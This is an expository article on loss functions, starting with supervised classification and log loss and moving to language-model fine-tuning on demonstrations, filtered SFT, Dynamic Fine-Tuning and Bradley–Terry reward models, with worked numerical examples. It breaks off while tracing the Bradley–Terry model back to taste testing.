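# Loss Minimisation in Supervised Learning and in Training Language Models on Preferences

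## How supervised learning compares a prediction with a target

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from examples that pair an input, such as a photograph, with a target, the output the program should give. A model is a mathematical function that turns the input into a prediction, using adjustable numbers called parameters. A loss is a number that measures how badly the prediction fits the target. Training means changing the parameters until the average loss over the examples is small.

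Developers of language models use the same procedure late in training, with a less common target. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a model learns to predict which one they marked. Because the target is a person's judgement of two texts, it is much less obvious what a low loss proves. The ordinary case comes first here because nearly every formula in preference training is a formula from ordinary classification with a different quantity in place of the prediction.

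### From an input to a smaller loss

Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, walk through the procedure on a single example. A particle leaves energy in the sensors of a detector, and the physicist wants to know whether it was an electron or a proton. The input $x$ is the list of sensor readings. The target $y$ is 0 for an electron and 1 for a proton. Nobody can write down a formula for what protons look like across many sensors, but physicists do have a simulator, and it produces as many labelled examples as they want. They choose a neural network $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for all its parameters, and a loss $\ell$ that compares the network's output with the label. Over $n$ examples the average loss is

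$$\hat R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. Empirical risk minimisation is the search for the parameters that make it smallest, $\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \hat R(\theta)$, and most supervised learning is a version of it.

The search itself usually runs by gradient descent. The gradient $\nabla \hat R(\theta)$ lists, for every parameter, how fast the average loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. A training step moves all the parameters the other way:

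$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \lambda\, \nabla \hat R(\theta),$$

where $\lambda$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. In practice trainers often estimate the gradient from one randomly chosen example, or from a few, instead of going through the whole dataset each time.

After training, the physicists compute the average loss again on a test set of examples that were not used in training. Duarte and colleagues warn against using the test set to make decisions about the model, such as which of two networks to keep, but people often ignore this warning. Those decisions should be made with a third portion of the data, the validation set.

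### Why the test data must resemble the training data

The loss on the training examples is of little interest in itself, since their answers are already known. What matters is the risk, $R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)]$, the expected loss on a fresh case. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, connect the two by an equation that they admit is a tautology:

$$R(\theta) = \hat R(\theta) + \big(R(\theta) - \hat R(\theta)\big).$$

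Training reduces the first term. The term in brackets is the generalisation gap, which must also be small. A small gap is not enough on its own, because a predictor that outputs 0 for every input has practically no gap but is useless.

If the training examples are independent draws from one probability distribution, and future cases come from the same distribution, then the gap between training loss and risk should be small. For a predictor fixed in advance, the average loss on $n$ examples is a sample average, which approaches the risk as $n$ grows. Training weakens this argument because it chooses the predictor using those same examples. A flexible enough model can overfit, meaning that it fits chance patterns in the examples, so its training loss goes to zero while its risk stays large. However, very large neural networks often fit their training data exactly and still predict well on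 test data, and researchers are still working out why. The sampling argument applies fully to the test set, because the predictor was fixed before anyone computed its loss there.

All of this assumes that the training data and the data the network is later used on have the same distribution, and the error can be large when they differ. Duarte and colleagues describe one way this can happen. Suppose the physicists train on equal numbers of simulated electrons and protons, and for some reading the network correctly gives a probability of 0.9 that the particle is a proton, because such readings come from protons nine times as often as from electrons in the simulated data. In the real experiment, only one particle in a hundred is a proton. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of 9 to 1 must be multiplied by 1 to 99, which gives odds of 1 to 11, or a probability of about 0.08. The network still gives 0.9,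 and testing it on more data from the same simulator would not have revealed the error.

That is also a mild case. Protons still look like protons and only the proportions differ, so a physicist who knows both sets of proportions can correct the output with the same theorem. If the inputs themselves come to look different, no such formula is available. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the common distribution as a mathematical idealisation and not a claim about how real data arise. Hardt and Recht invite the reader to imagine drawing a random sample of spoken English sentences, which illustrates the problem because it is unclear what the population is. That example is much closer to language models than the particle example is.

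### Squared error and log loss from one principle

So far the loss $\ell$ could be anything. One could choose it by taste, but there is a principle that delivers the common choices, and Berzal (2025), in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*, goes through the derivations. The principle is maximum likelihood: choose the parameters under which the observed targets would have been most probable. If the examples are independent, the probability of all the targets together is a product, $\prod_i p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. The loss on one example is therefore

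$$\ell = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

and the only thing left to decide is what kind of distribution the targets follow.

Take first a target that is a number, such as a temperature. Assume that it equals the model's prediction plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Then

$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{(y-f_\theta(x))^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

The last term does not depend on the prediction, and with a fixed variance the factor $1/2\sigma^2$ only rescales the rest. This leaves squared error, $(y-f_\theta(x))^2$.

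Different assumptions about noise can lead to different predictions from the same data. If an input appears three times, with targets 2, 3 and 7, squared error is lowest at their mean, 4. Laplace noise, which allows more outliers than Gaussian noise, leads by the same derivation to absolute error, $|y-f_\theta(x)|$, which is lowest at the median, 3.

Now let the target be a label, 0 or 1, and let the model output $p$, its probability for label 1. The probability of the observed label is $p$ if $y=1$ and $1-p$ if $y=0$, which fits into one expression, $p^{y}(1-p)^{1-y}$. Its negative logarithm is

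$$\ell = -\big[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big].$$

This is log loss, also called cross-entropy loss. Since $y$ is 0 or 1, one of the two terms is always zero, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed label. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 for the observed label gives a loss of 0.105, a probability of 0.6 gives 0.511, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.303. For a dataset of these three examples, the average loss is 0.973. The product of the three probabilities is 0.054, and minus its logarithm is 2.919, which equals the sum of the three losses, as the derivation requires.

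The loss for the confident mistake is about twenty-two times the loss for the confident success. The loss has no upper limit, and it is infinite if a model gives probability zero to something that then happens. With more than two labels, the loss is still the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed label. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) adds a loss for counts, derived from the Poisson distribution.

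### Logits and the size of a correction

The last layer of a neural network produces a number $z$ that can lie anywhere between minus and plus infinity, whereas a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. The sigmoid function makes the conversion, and its inverse, the logit, undoes it:

$$p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

People also use "logit" for the number $z$ itself. Logits of 0, 0.405 and 2.197 correspond to probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Changing the sign of the logit swaps $p$ and $1-p$, so a logit of −2.197 corresponds to a probability of 0.1.

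Gradient descent needs to know how the loss changes with $z$. The chain rule gives the answer in two steps. With respect to the probability, the slope of the log loss is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p} = -\frac{y}{p}+\frac{1-y}{1-p} = \frac{p-y}{p(1-p)},$$

and the slope of the sigmoid is $\partial p/\partial z = p(1-p)$. Multiplying them cancels the awkward factor:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} = p - y.$$

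The gradient of the log loss with respect to the logit is the prediction minus the target. If the model gives a probability of 0.6 to a label that occurred, the gradient is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so raising the logit lowers the loss. A gradient descent step on the logit with learning rate 1 moves it from 0.405 to 0.805. The probability rises to 0.69 and the loss falls from 0.511 to 0.369.

For a weight that multiplies an input feature in the last layer, the gradient is the same difference between prediction and target, multiplied by the feature. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) illustrates this with a classifier that mistakes a star for something else. The star contributes a larger correction if the classifier gave the wrong class a probability of 0.9 than if it gave 0.6. Examples that the model already predicts well contribute little, but not zero, because $\sigma(z)$ approaches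 1 without reaching it.

The cancellation explains why classifiers rarely use squared error on top of a sigmoid. The slope of $(p-y)^2$ with respect to the logit is $2(p-y)\,p(1-p)$, where the factor $p(1-p)$ does not cancel. If the model gives probability 0.01 to a label that occurred, log loss has a slope of −0.99 and squared error a slope of about −0.02, so under squared error the worst mistake in the dataset would hardly change the parameters. Berzal shows that the slope has no such factor whenever the output function and the loss belong to the same distribution, as with a sigmoid and log loss, or an unconverted output and squared error.

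### Why training does not count mistakes

The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, so its average is the share of wrong classifications. It is the natural loss when the goal is for a classifier to be right as often as possible, as it usually is, but training almost never minimises it.

If the classifier chooses whichever label has a probability above one half, it gets the first two of the earlier examples right and the third wrong. Raising the probability of the observed label in the third example from 0.1 to 0.4 leaves the share of wrong classifications at one third, but lowers the log loss on that example from 2.303 to 0.916. The 0-1 loss stays constant until the probability crosses one half, where it drops abruptly. Its gradient is zero before that point, so gradient descent cannot use it to improve the prediction. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) also notes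 that log loss falls smoothly as predictions improve, even before they cross the decision boundary. A different search method would not solve the problem with the 0-1 loss in general. Hardt and Recht note that minimising it on a training set is NP-hard even for linear rules, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

Trainers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smoother function that stands in for the quantity they care about. Surrogates include log loss, squared error and the hinge loss, which stops penalising an example once the classifier gets it right by a set distance. Consistency is the property that makes a surrogate legitimate. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) defines a surrogate as consistent if any sequence of classifiers that drives the surrogate risk to its minimum also drives the 0-1 risk to its minimum.

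That guarantee applies only at the minimum. Elsewhere, log loss and 0-1 loss can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose model A gives the observed labels of three examples probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, while model B gives each 0.45. A misclassifies only the third example, while B misclassifies all three. But A's average log loss is 1.61 and B's is 0.80, because A's one confident mistake adds more to its total loss than B's three mistakes add to B's. The example is contrived, but it shows that readers can't determine the number of correct classifications from log loss alone. Hardt and Recht write that some surrogates have a provable relation to the 0-1 loss, but that practitioners mostly use surrogates as heuristics and judge the results by trial and error.

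### The lowest log loss that is possible

Log loss is useful as more than a substitute for the number of mistakes. Suppose a hundred people see the same two answers and seventy prefer the first. No model can predict each person's choice from the answers alone, because all hundred examples have the same input. What should the model output?

Write $q$ for the true frequency, here 0.7, and $p$ for the predicted probability. The average log loss is

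$$L(p) = -q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p).$$

Its derivative, $-q/p+(1-q)/(1-p)$, is zero exactly when $p=q$. The second derivative, $q/p^2+(1-q)/(1-p)^2$, is positive everywhere, so this is the only minimum, and the best prediction is 0.7. Statisticians call a loss with this property a strictly proper scoring rule, because a forecaster does best on average only by stating the true probability.

Even at its minimum the loss is not zero. It splits into two parts:

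$$L(p) = \underbrace{-\sum_k q_k\log q_k}_{\text{entropy of } q} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_k q_k\log\frac{q_k}{p_k}}_{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}$$

Here $k$ runs over the possible labels. The entropy measures how unpredictable the labels are in themselves, and no model can do anything about it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution lies from the true one. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. To verify the split, write $\log p_k$ as $\log q_k-\log(q_k/p_k)$ and add up. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) states the same result for forecasts of continuous quantities. For the seventy-thirty split the numbers are these:

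| Predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer | Share of choices predicted wrongly | Average log loss | Entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 30% | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| 0.70 | 30% | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 30% | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 30% | 1.39 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

The 0-1 loss is the same for all four models because each gives the first answer the higher probability. Log loss differs between them and is higher for the overconfident ones. The table also shows that a log loss means little by itself. A model that outputs one half for everything has a loss of 0.69, so 0.61 looks like a poor result, but here it is the lowest expected loss possible. Judging a loss requires knowing the entropy, which depends on the true frequencies, and these can't be determined from data in which each input occurs only once.

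The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions because it is an average over the first one. If the true frequency is 0.7 and the prediction is 0.9, the divergence is 0.15 with the true distribution first and 0.12 with the prediction first.

Berzal concludes that proper scoring rules ensure calibrated probabilities, meaning that events to which the model assigns a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. That seems too strong for an actual trained network. The derivation assumes that the model can output any probability for any input and that training reaches the exact minimum of the average loss over the true distribution. Real training uses a finite sample and a limited model, and it may stop early. It is safer to work with Zhao's more cautious statement that a network with a small logistic loss (log loss as a function of the logit) may still be poorly calibrated.

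### What a language model outputs, and what a preference record contains

A language model is a classifier with a great many labels. Its input is the text so far, and the labels are the tokens, words or pieces of words, that could come next. The network produces one logit $z_k$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function, the sigmoid's counterpart for many labels, converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

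$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

*Random Feature Representation Boosting* (2025) shows that the gradient keeps its simple form, the predicted probability minus the target, for any number of labels. In next-token prediction, it is $p_k-1$ for the token that came next and $p_k$ for every other token. One training step therefore raises the logit of the token that came next and lowers the logit of every other token in proportion to its predicted probability.

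Probabilities for single tokens give a probability for a whole answer. Let $x$ be the prompt and let the answer $y$ consist of the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the last of which marks the end. By the chain rule of probability,

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Each factor is the model's output at one position, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Because of this conditioning, the product needs no assumption of independence, unlike the earlier product over training examples. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, its probability is 0.054, and its log loss is again 2.919, the sum of the tokens' log losses. Whole answers tend to have tiny probabilities (a hundred tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.00003), so people nearly always work with logarithms. Researchers who train on preferences call a language model a policy when they treat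 it as such a distribution over answers, which explains the letter $\pi$.

Preference data differ from a list of inputs with correct outputs. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual form. A human rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks one. The record keeps the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ (for "win") and the rejected answer $y_l$ (for "loss"). The prompt might be a question about why leaves turn yellow in autumn, the preferred answer two sentences on chlorophyll, and the rejected one a longer text that digresses into gardening advice. The record does not show how much the rater preferred the chosen answer, whether another rater would have agreed, or whether the chosen answer was any good.

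Tang and colleagues treat predicting such choices as binary classification. The input is the two answers, and the label is 1 if the rater chose the first and −1 if the rater chose the second. The share of wrongly predicted choices is again the 0-1 loss, and training uses a smooth surrogate for the reasons above. A language model gives the probability that it would write a given answer, but the task is to predict whether a person would prefer that answer to another. A bland reply can be very likely and still lose most comparisons. The usual solution is to give each answer a score and use the difference between the two scores as the logit, an assumption called the Bradley–Terry model.

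## Fine-tuning on demonstrations: the written answer as target

Developers usually train a language model in three stages, according to Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on the subject. The model first learns to continue ordinary text, then learns from prompts with written answers, and finally learns from comparisons between answers. The second stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is the simplest case of supervised learning on a language model, because the target is a text that somebody wrote.

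### One answer, token by token

Take the question about yellow leaves again, and suppose the demonstration is the very short answer "Less chlorophyll". It has three tokens: "Less", "chlorophyll" and a marker that ends the answer. Given the prompt, the model assigns "Less" a probability of, say, 0.5. Given the prompt and "Less", it assigns "chlorophyll" 0.8. Given both words it assigns the end marker only 0.25, perhaps because most texts it has seen would have gone on. The three log losses are 0.693, 0.223 and 1.386. They add up to 2.303, and their mean is 0.768. In general,

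$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}) = -\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) uses the same sum for a model that operates apps. The input also includes the current screen, and the target is a written chain of reasoning followed by an action.

At the second position, the input contains "Less" because the demonstrator wrote it, although the model would have started differently half the time. Practitioners call this use of the demonstrator's text as input teacher forcing. The input at every position is known in advance, so the trainer can compute all the losses at once without generating any text.

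If trainers average the loss over all tokens in a batch, a 300-token answer has a hundred times the weight of a three-token one; if they first average within each answer, the two count equally. Trainers also usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, because the aim is to train the model to answer questions. Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, tried including them on seven datasets. This helped most when the prompts were long and the answers short, or when there were few training examples. The models then had a higher loss on the training answers but a lower one on test answers, so the extra prediction task seems to have reduced overfitting.

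### Fitting the demonstrators, faults included

Let $q(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a demonstrator answers prompt $x$ with $y$. Like any other average log loss, the average SFT loss is the sum of the entropy of $q$ and the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. The loss is lowest when the model gives each answer exactly as often as the demonstrators do.

Minimising the loss on demonstrations trains a model to match the demonstrators, including their mistakes. Suppose one demonstrator in ten gives the wrong date for some event. A model that also gives the wrong date 10% of the time has an average loss of 0.325 on that choice, while a model that gives it only 1% of the time has a loss of 0.470. The second model's loss is higher because it is right more often than the demonstrators. Users can partly avoid this problem by always taking the most probable answer, which is the right date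 for both models, but that works only when the mistakes are in the minority.

Models can also write the demonstrations. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that search for and combine information, notes that expert demonstrations are expensive to collect by hand. Developers therefore often have a strong model write answers to train a weaker one, or fine-tune a model repeatedly on its own output. In either case, $q$ is a model's distribution and includes that model's faults.

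### When the model continues from its own words

After training, the model predicts each token from the prompt and its own previous tokens, instead of the true ones. An early mistake can thus lead to a text unlike anything in the demonstrations, where further mistakes become more likely.

Imitation learning researchers knew of this problem long before language models. In the 1980s, ALVINN, a neural network, learned to steer a van from recordings of a human driver. The driver never strayed far from the proper path, so the recordings contained no examples of how to get back to it.

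The SFT loss is poor at detecting occasional bad answers. If a model writes exactly like the demonstrators nine times out of ten and produces gibberish otherwise, every real demonstration has 0.9 times the probability it should have. This adds $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.105$ to the loss of a whole answer, or about 0.001 per token for an answer of a hundred tokens. Few people would notice a mean loss of 0.769 instead of 0.768, even though a tenth of the answers are useless. Zero divergence from the demonstrators would rule out the gibberish, because the model would then write just as they do, but a nearly perfect average loss per token does not.

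The obvious remedy is to collect demonstrations for the situations the model gets into. The training data in the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* include corrected actions so that the model learns to recover after a wrong step. *Why do we need RLHF?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites a study in which a small model followed instructions better after training on its own generated text, with a large model as teacher, than after ordinary SFT. The post notes that the cause is uncertain, since few studies connect poor instruction following with this mismatch between training and use.

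### What a demonstration leaves out

Even if the demonstrator is perfect, an SFT record contains one answer and no information about any other, and this affects every training step. Suppose that at the first position the model assigns probability 0.5 to "Less", 0.3 to "Because" and 0.2 to "Frost", and the demonstration begins with "Less". By the gradient rule for softmax, a step raises the logit of "Less" in proportion to 0.5 and lowers the other two in proportion to 0.3 and 0.2. "Because" could begin an excellent answer and "Frost" probably begins a false one, but training lowers the logit of "Because" more, since it was more probable. Over a large dataset, other demonstrations may begin with "Because" and offset this.

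The loss also doesn't grade the quality of an answer. Each token has the same weight whether the answer was written carefully or in a hurry, and training can make a bad answer less likely only by making other answers more likely. A preference pair, by contrast, includes a rejected answer for the model to move away from. Raschka points out that it also doesn't treat the preferred answer as the only valid one.

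### Fine-tuning only on selected answers

A partial remedy is to collect many answers, discard the bad ones and run ordinary SFT on the rest. A person, a program that checks solutions, or another model that scores answers can judge which to keep. The loss stays the same, but the target distribution changes. If $\mu(y\mid x)$ is the distribution of answers before selection and $R$ is 1 for those kept and 0 for the others, the model fits a distribution proportional to $\mu(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives this description and allows $R$ to be any positive score, so that better answers get more weight.

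*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model for mathematics. Before this training, the model averaged 15.9% on five mathematics benchmarks. SFT on written solutions to 100,000 problems raised the average to 18.0%. In the second method, the model answered 100,000 problems four times each, and SFT on the correct answers, about 140,000 of them, gave an average of 24.0%. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the model keeps generating new answers and receives rewards for them, gave 32.0%.

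These results fall in the usual order. *Agent Q* (2024) notes that filtering followed by SFT tends to do worse than standard reinforcement learning on text, particularly on reasoning. Filtering discards failed attempts instead of learning from them, and a problem with no successful attempts provides no training examples.

### A lower bound on the expected reward

In reinforcement learning the model generates answers, each answer earns a reward, and training tries to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(x,y)]$. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, argue that SFT on selected answers does something close to this. They build on older results about reward-weighted training, and the derivation is short. First they rewrite the expected reward as an average over the source of the data:

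$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,R(x,y)\right].$$

Then they apply the inequality $u\ge 1+\log u$ to the ratio. Since $R$ is never negative, this gives

$$J(\theta)\;\ge\; c\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{selected}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+C,$$

where $c$ is the share of answers that pass the selection and $C$ does not depend on $\theta$. The expectation on the right is minus the SFT loss on the selected answers. Lowering that loss therefore raises a quantity that the expected reward can't fall below.

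Qin and Springenberg drop $C$ for simplicity, which does not affect training but does change what the inequality means. The logarithm of a text's probability is never positive, so without $C$ the inequality only means that a reward of zero or more is at least as large as a number that is zero or less.

They test the argument on a toy problem with two levers. The left lever pays 1 half the time and the right lever always does. The source of the data pulls each equally often, so among the successful pulls the right lever appears twice as often as the left. SFT on these successes gives a policy that pulls right two thirds of the time. With $C$ included, the bound for this and some other policies is as follows:

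| Share of pulls on the right lever | Expected reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (the source) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2/3 (SFT on successes) | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 1 (the best policy) | 1 | −∞ |

The bound equals the reward at the source and reaches its maximum at the SFT policy, so the reward of an exact SFT solution is at least as high as the source's. This is a modest guarantee. Beyond the SFT policy, the bound falls while the reward still rises. The best available policy never pulls the left lever, but its SFT loss is infinite.

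Fresh data would help here, because the odds in favour of the right lever would double each time the SFT policy played again and was trained on its new successes, from 2 to 4, then to 8, and so on. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* argues more generally that training without negative examples keeps a model close to the source of its data, which limits its progress until it generates new answers.

The toy problem is harsher than mathematics in one respect, because the left lever sometimes succeeds by chance and so passes selection. If a checker always gives the same verdict on the same answer, a model that fitted the selected answers perfectly would write only answers that pass. Failures in practice must then come from finite data and imperfect fitting, and the bound gives little information about either.

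The bound's usefulness also depends on how the demonstrations are selected. With no selection, every demonstration has a reward of 1, so the source already has the highest possible reward and the inequality gives no reason to prefer one demonstration to another. If the judge keeps answers because they look tidy, the expected reward is the probability that an answer looks tidy.

### Tightening the bound

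Qin and Springenberg propose weighting each selected answer by $q(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$, where $q$ is now a slightly older copy of the model in training. In the toy problem, examples of pulling the right lever gain weight as the model comes to prefer it, and the model ends up pulling it every time. These weights can become very large for long texts, so the method limits their size.

The main experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning texts, which other researchers had selected for quality and diversity from a pool of 59,000 questions. The model solved 26.7% of the problems on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, before this training. Ordinary SFT on the same data had reached 56.7%, and the weighted version reached 66.7%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the corresponding scores were 49.0%, 60.6% and 64.1%. On the easier MATH 500, ordinary SFT scored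 94.4% and the weighted version 94.8%.

AIME 2024 has thirty problems, so the ten points are three problems. The experiment also departs from the theory in an important way. According to the paper, Google's Gemini Flash wrote the reasoning texts, and Qin and Springenberg had no access to its probabilities, so they used the Qwen model's starting version as $\mu$. The weights therefore compared the model with its starting version and not with the source of the data. The method may well be useful, but this experiment is weak evidence that the bound explains its success.

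### The SFT gradient as a policy gradient

Wu and colleagues begin with the gradient instead of the loss. In reinforcement learning, the policy gradient is the direction that raises the expected reward:

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

If each prompt has a single demonstration $y^*$, the SFT step can take the same form:

$$\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf 1[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

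The indicator $\mathbf 1[y=y^*]$ is 1 if the generated answer matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. When the expectation is written as a sum over all answers, each term has a factor $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ that cancels the denominator, and the indicator makes every term zero except the one for $y^*$.

So SFT has an implicit reward, $\mathbf 1[y=y^*]/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The answer "Less chlorophyll" has probability 0.1, so its reward is 10, which the model would receive in one attempt out of ten. An answer with probability 0.001 has a reward of 1,000. *GFT* (2026) derives the same formula and calls SFT a degenerate form of reinforcement learning, with a very sparse reward and high variance. Wu and colleagues also attribute excessively large gradients and SFT's poor performance on new problems to the division by $\pi_\theta$.

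The identity is correct, but I would not put much weight on it as a diagnosis.

The reward depends on the model, and its average is 1 whatever the model does, so training cannot raise it. The high variance would come from sampling answers until the model produced the demonstration by chance, a procedure that nobody uses. SFT trains on the demonstration directly. The gradients are also bounded at the logits, since the gradient for the logit of the demonstrated token is $p-1$, which never exceeds 1 in size.

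*Beyond Imitation* (2025) offers another interpretation of SFT, based on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. If later rewards are not discounted and a mild regularity condition holds, minimising the token-level SFT loss is equivalent to one such method, and the logits act as estimates of future reward. This interpretation assumes that the demonstrators were competent, so it would treat a wrong date in a demonstration as rewarding.

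### What happens when the weighting changes

Wu and colleagues' remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's log loss by the token's own probability $p$, which the trainer treats as a constant when computing the gradient. The gradient for the demonstrated token's logit becomes $p(p-1)$. For a token with probability 0.5, this halves the correction from −0.5 to −0.25. For one with probability 0.01, the correction shrinks from −0.99 to about −0.01. As with squared error on top of a sigmoid, the worst mistakes produce almost no correction. DFT does this deliberately, on the theory that a token with very low probability under the model is often not worth fitting.

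The effect was large on mathematics. DFT raised the small Qwen model's score from 15.9% to 31.6%, whereas SFT had raised it only to 18.0%. On OlympiadBench, one of the harder benchmarks, SFT had lowered the model's score from 15.9% to 12.6%, but DFT raised it to 27.1%.

But the derivation weights a whole answer by its probability, and that version scored 15.75%, slightly below the untrained model. Whole answers have such small probabilities that this weighting leaves almost no training signal. The gain came from weighting each token separately, which Wu and colleagues did for numerical stability.

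Results from Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, who tested DFT independently, also show that the benefit depends on the task:

| Test | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 100,000 examples (Wu and colleagues) | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Factual questions (Wu and colleagues) | 31.2% | 36.6% | 30.1% |
| Mathematics, 10,000 examples (Zhu and colleagues) | 12.6% | 16.7% | 27.8% |
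| Medical knowledge, 10,000 examples (Zhu and colleagues) | 31.4% | 33.4% | 29.2% |
| Medical knowledge, 100,000 examples (Zhu and colleagues) | 31.4% | 35.7% | 38.1% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the factual result to DFT reinforcing outputs the model already gives high probability, which does not help when the aim is to teach it something new. With ten times the data, however, DFT also overtook SFT on medical knowledge (last row), which complicates that explanation.

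*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports less favourable results. DFT slightly lowered the AIME 2024 score, from the starting model's 11.3% to 10.7%, while Qin and Springenberg's weighting raised it to 17.6%. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the two methods lowered the score from 73.9% to 47.3% and 43.9%. Neither interpretation of SFT as reinforcement learning predicts such a large loss on a skill outside the training data.

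Zhu and colleagues attribute the instability of DFT to a feedback loop. Examples to which the model assigns high probability get more weight, which raises their probability further, and the model drifts from its starting point while learning from fewer and fewer examples. When they added a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model, the score with 10,000 medical examples rose from 29.2% to 42.0%. The penalty alone can't explain this gain, because ordinary SFT with a KL penalty scored 31.0%, less than SFT without one.

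## Reward models: the human's choice as target

To create a preference record, a person only has to choose between two existing answers rather than write a demonstration. People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written. Reinforcement learning requires a numerical score for every answer the language model generates, and the recorded choices do not provide one. Developers therefore train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a single score, to predict people's choices. They then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty on its KL divergence from the reference model.

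### From two scores to a probability

Predicting a choice is binary classification, with the prompt $x$ and both answers as input. The reward model $r_\theta$ scores each answer separately, and the difference between the scores serves as the logit:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_1)-r_\theta(x,y_2)\big)=\frac{e^{r_\theta(x,y_1)}}{e^{r_\theta(x,y_1)}+e^{r_\theta(x,y_2)}}.$$

Here $y_1\succ y_2$ means that the person prefers the first answer. This assumption is called the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the short answer on chlorophyll scores 1.2 for the question about yellow leaves, and the one that digresses into gardening scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the short answer is $\sigma(0.8)=0.690$.

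If the $n$ choices are independent, maximum likelihood again leads to the average log loss:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i})-r_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

The formula no longer includes the label because the trainer always subtracts the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's, so the label is always 1. In the example, the loss is $-\log 0.690=0.371$. If the person had chosen the gardening answer instead, the margin would be −0.8, the probability of the observed choice would be 0.310 and the loss would be 1.171.

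The gradient with respect to the logit is still the prediction minus the target, here 0.690 − 1 = −0.310. A step directly on the scores with learning rate 1 raises the preferred answer's score to 1.510 and lowers the rejected one's to 0.090. The probability rises to 0.805 and the loss falls to 0.216. Had the person chosen the gardening answer, its score would have risen by 0.690 and the other answer's would have fallen by the same amount.

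### Taste tests and chess

The model is much older than language models. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, and Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, explains that his interest came from sensory testing. Nobody has a measuring scale for flavour, and tasters tire quickly, so it is easier to give them two samples at a time and ask which is better. Bradley and Terry gave each product a positive "worth" $v_i$ and assumed that

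$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{v_i}{v_i+v_j}.$$

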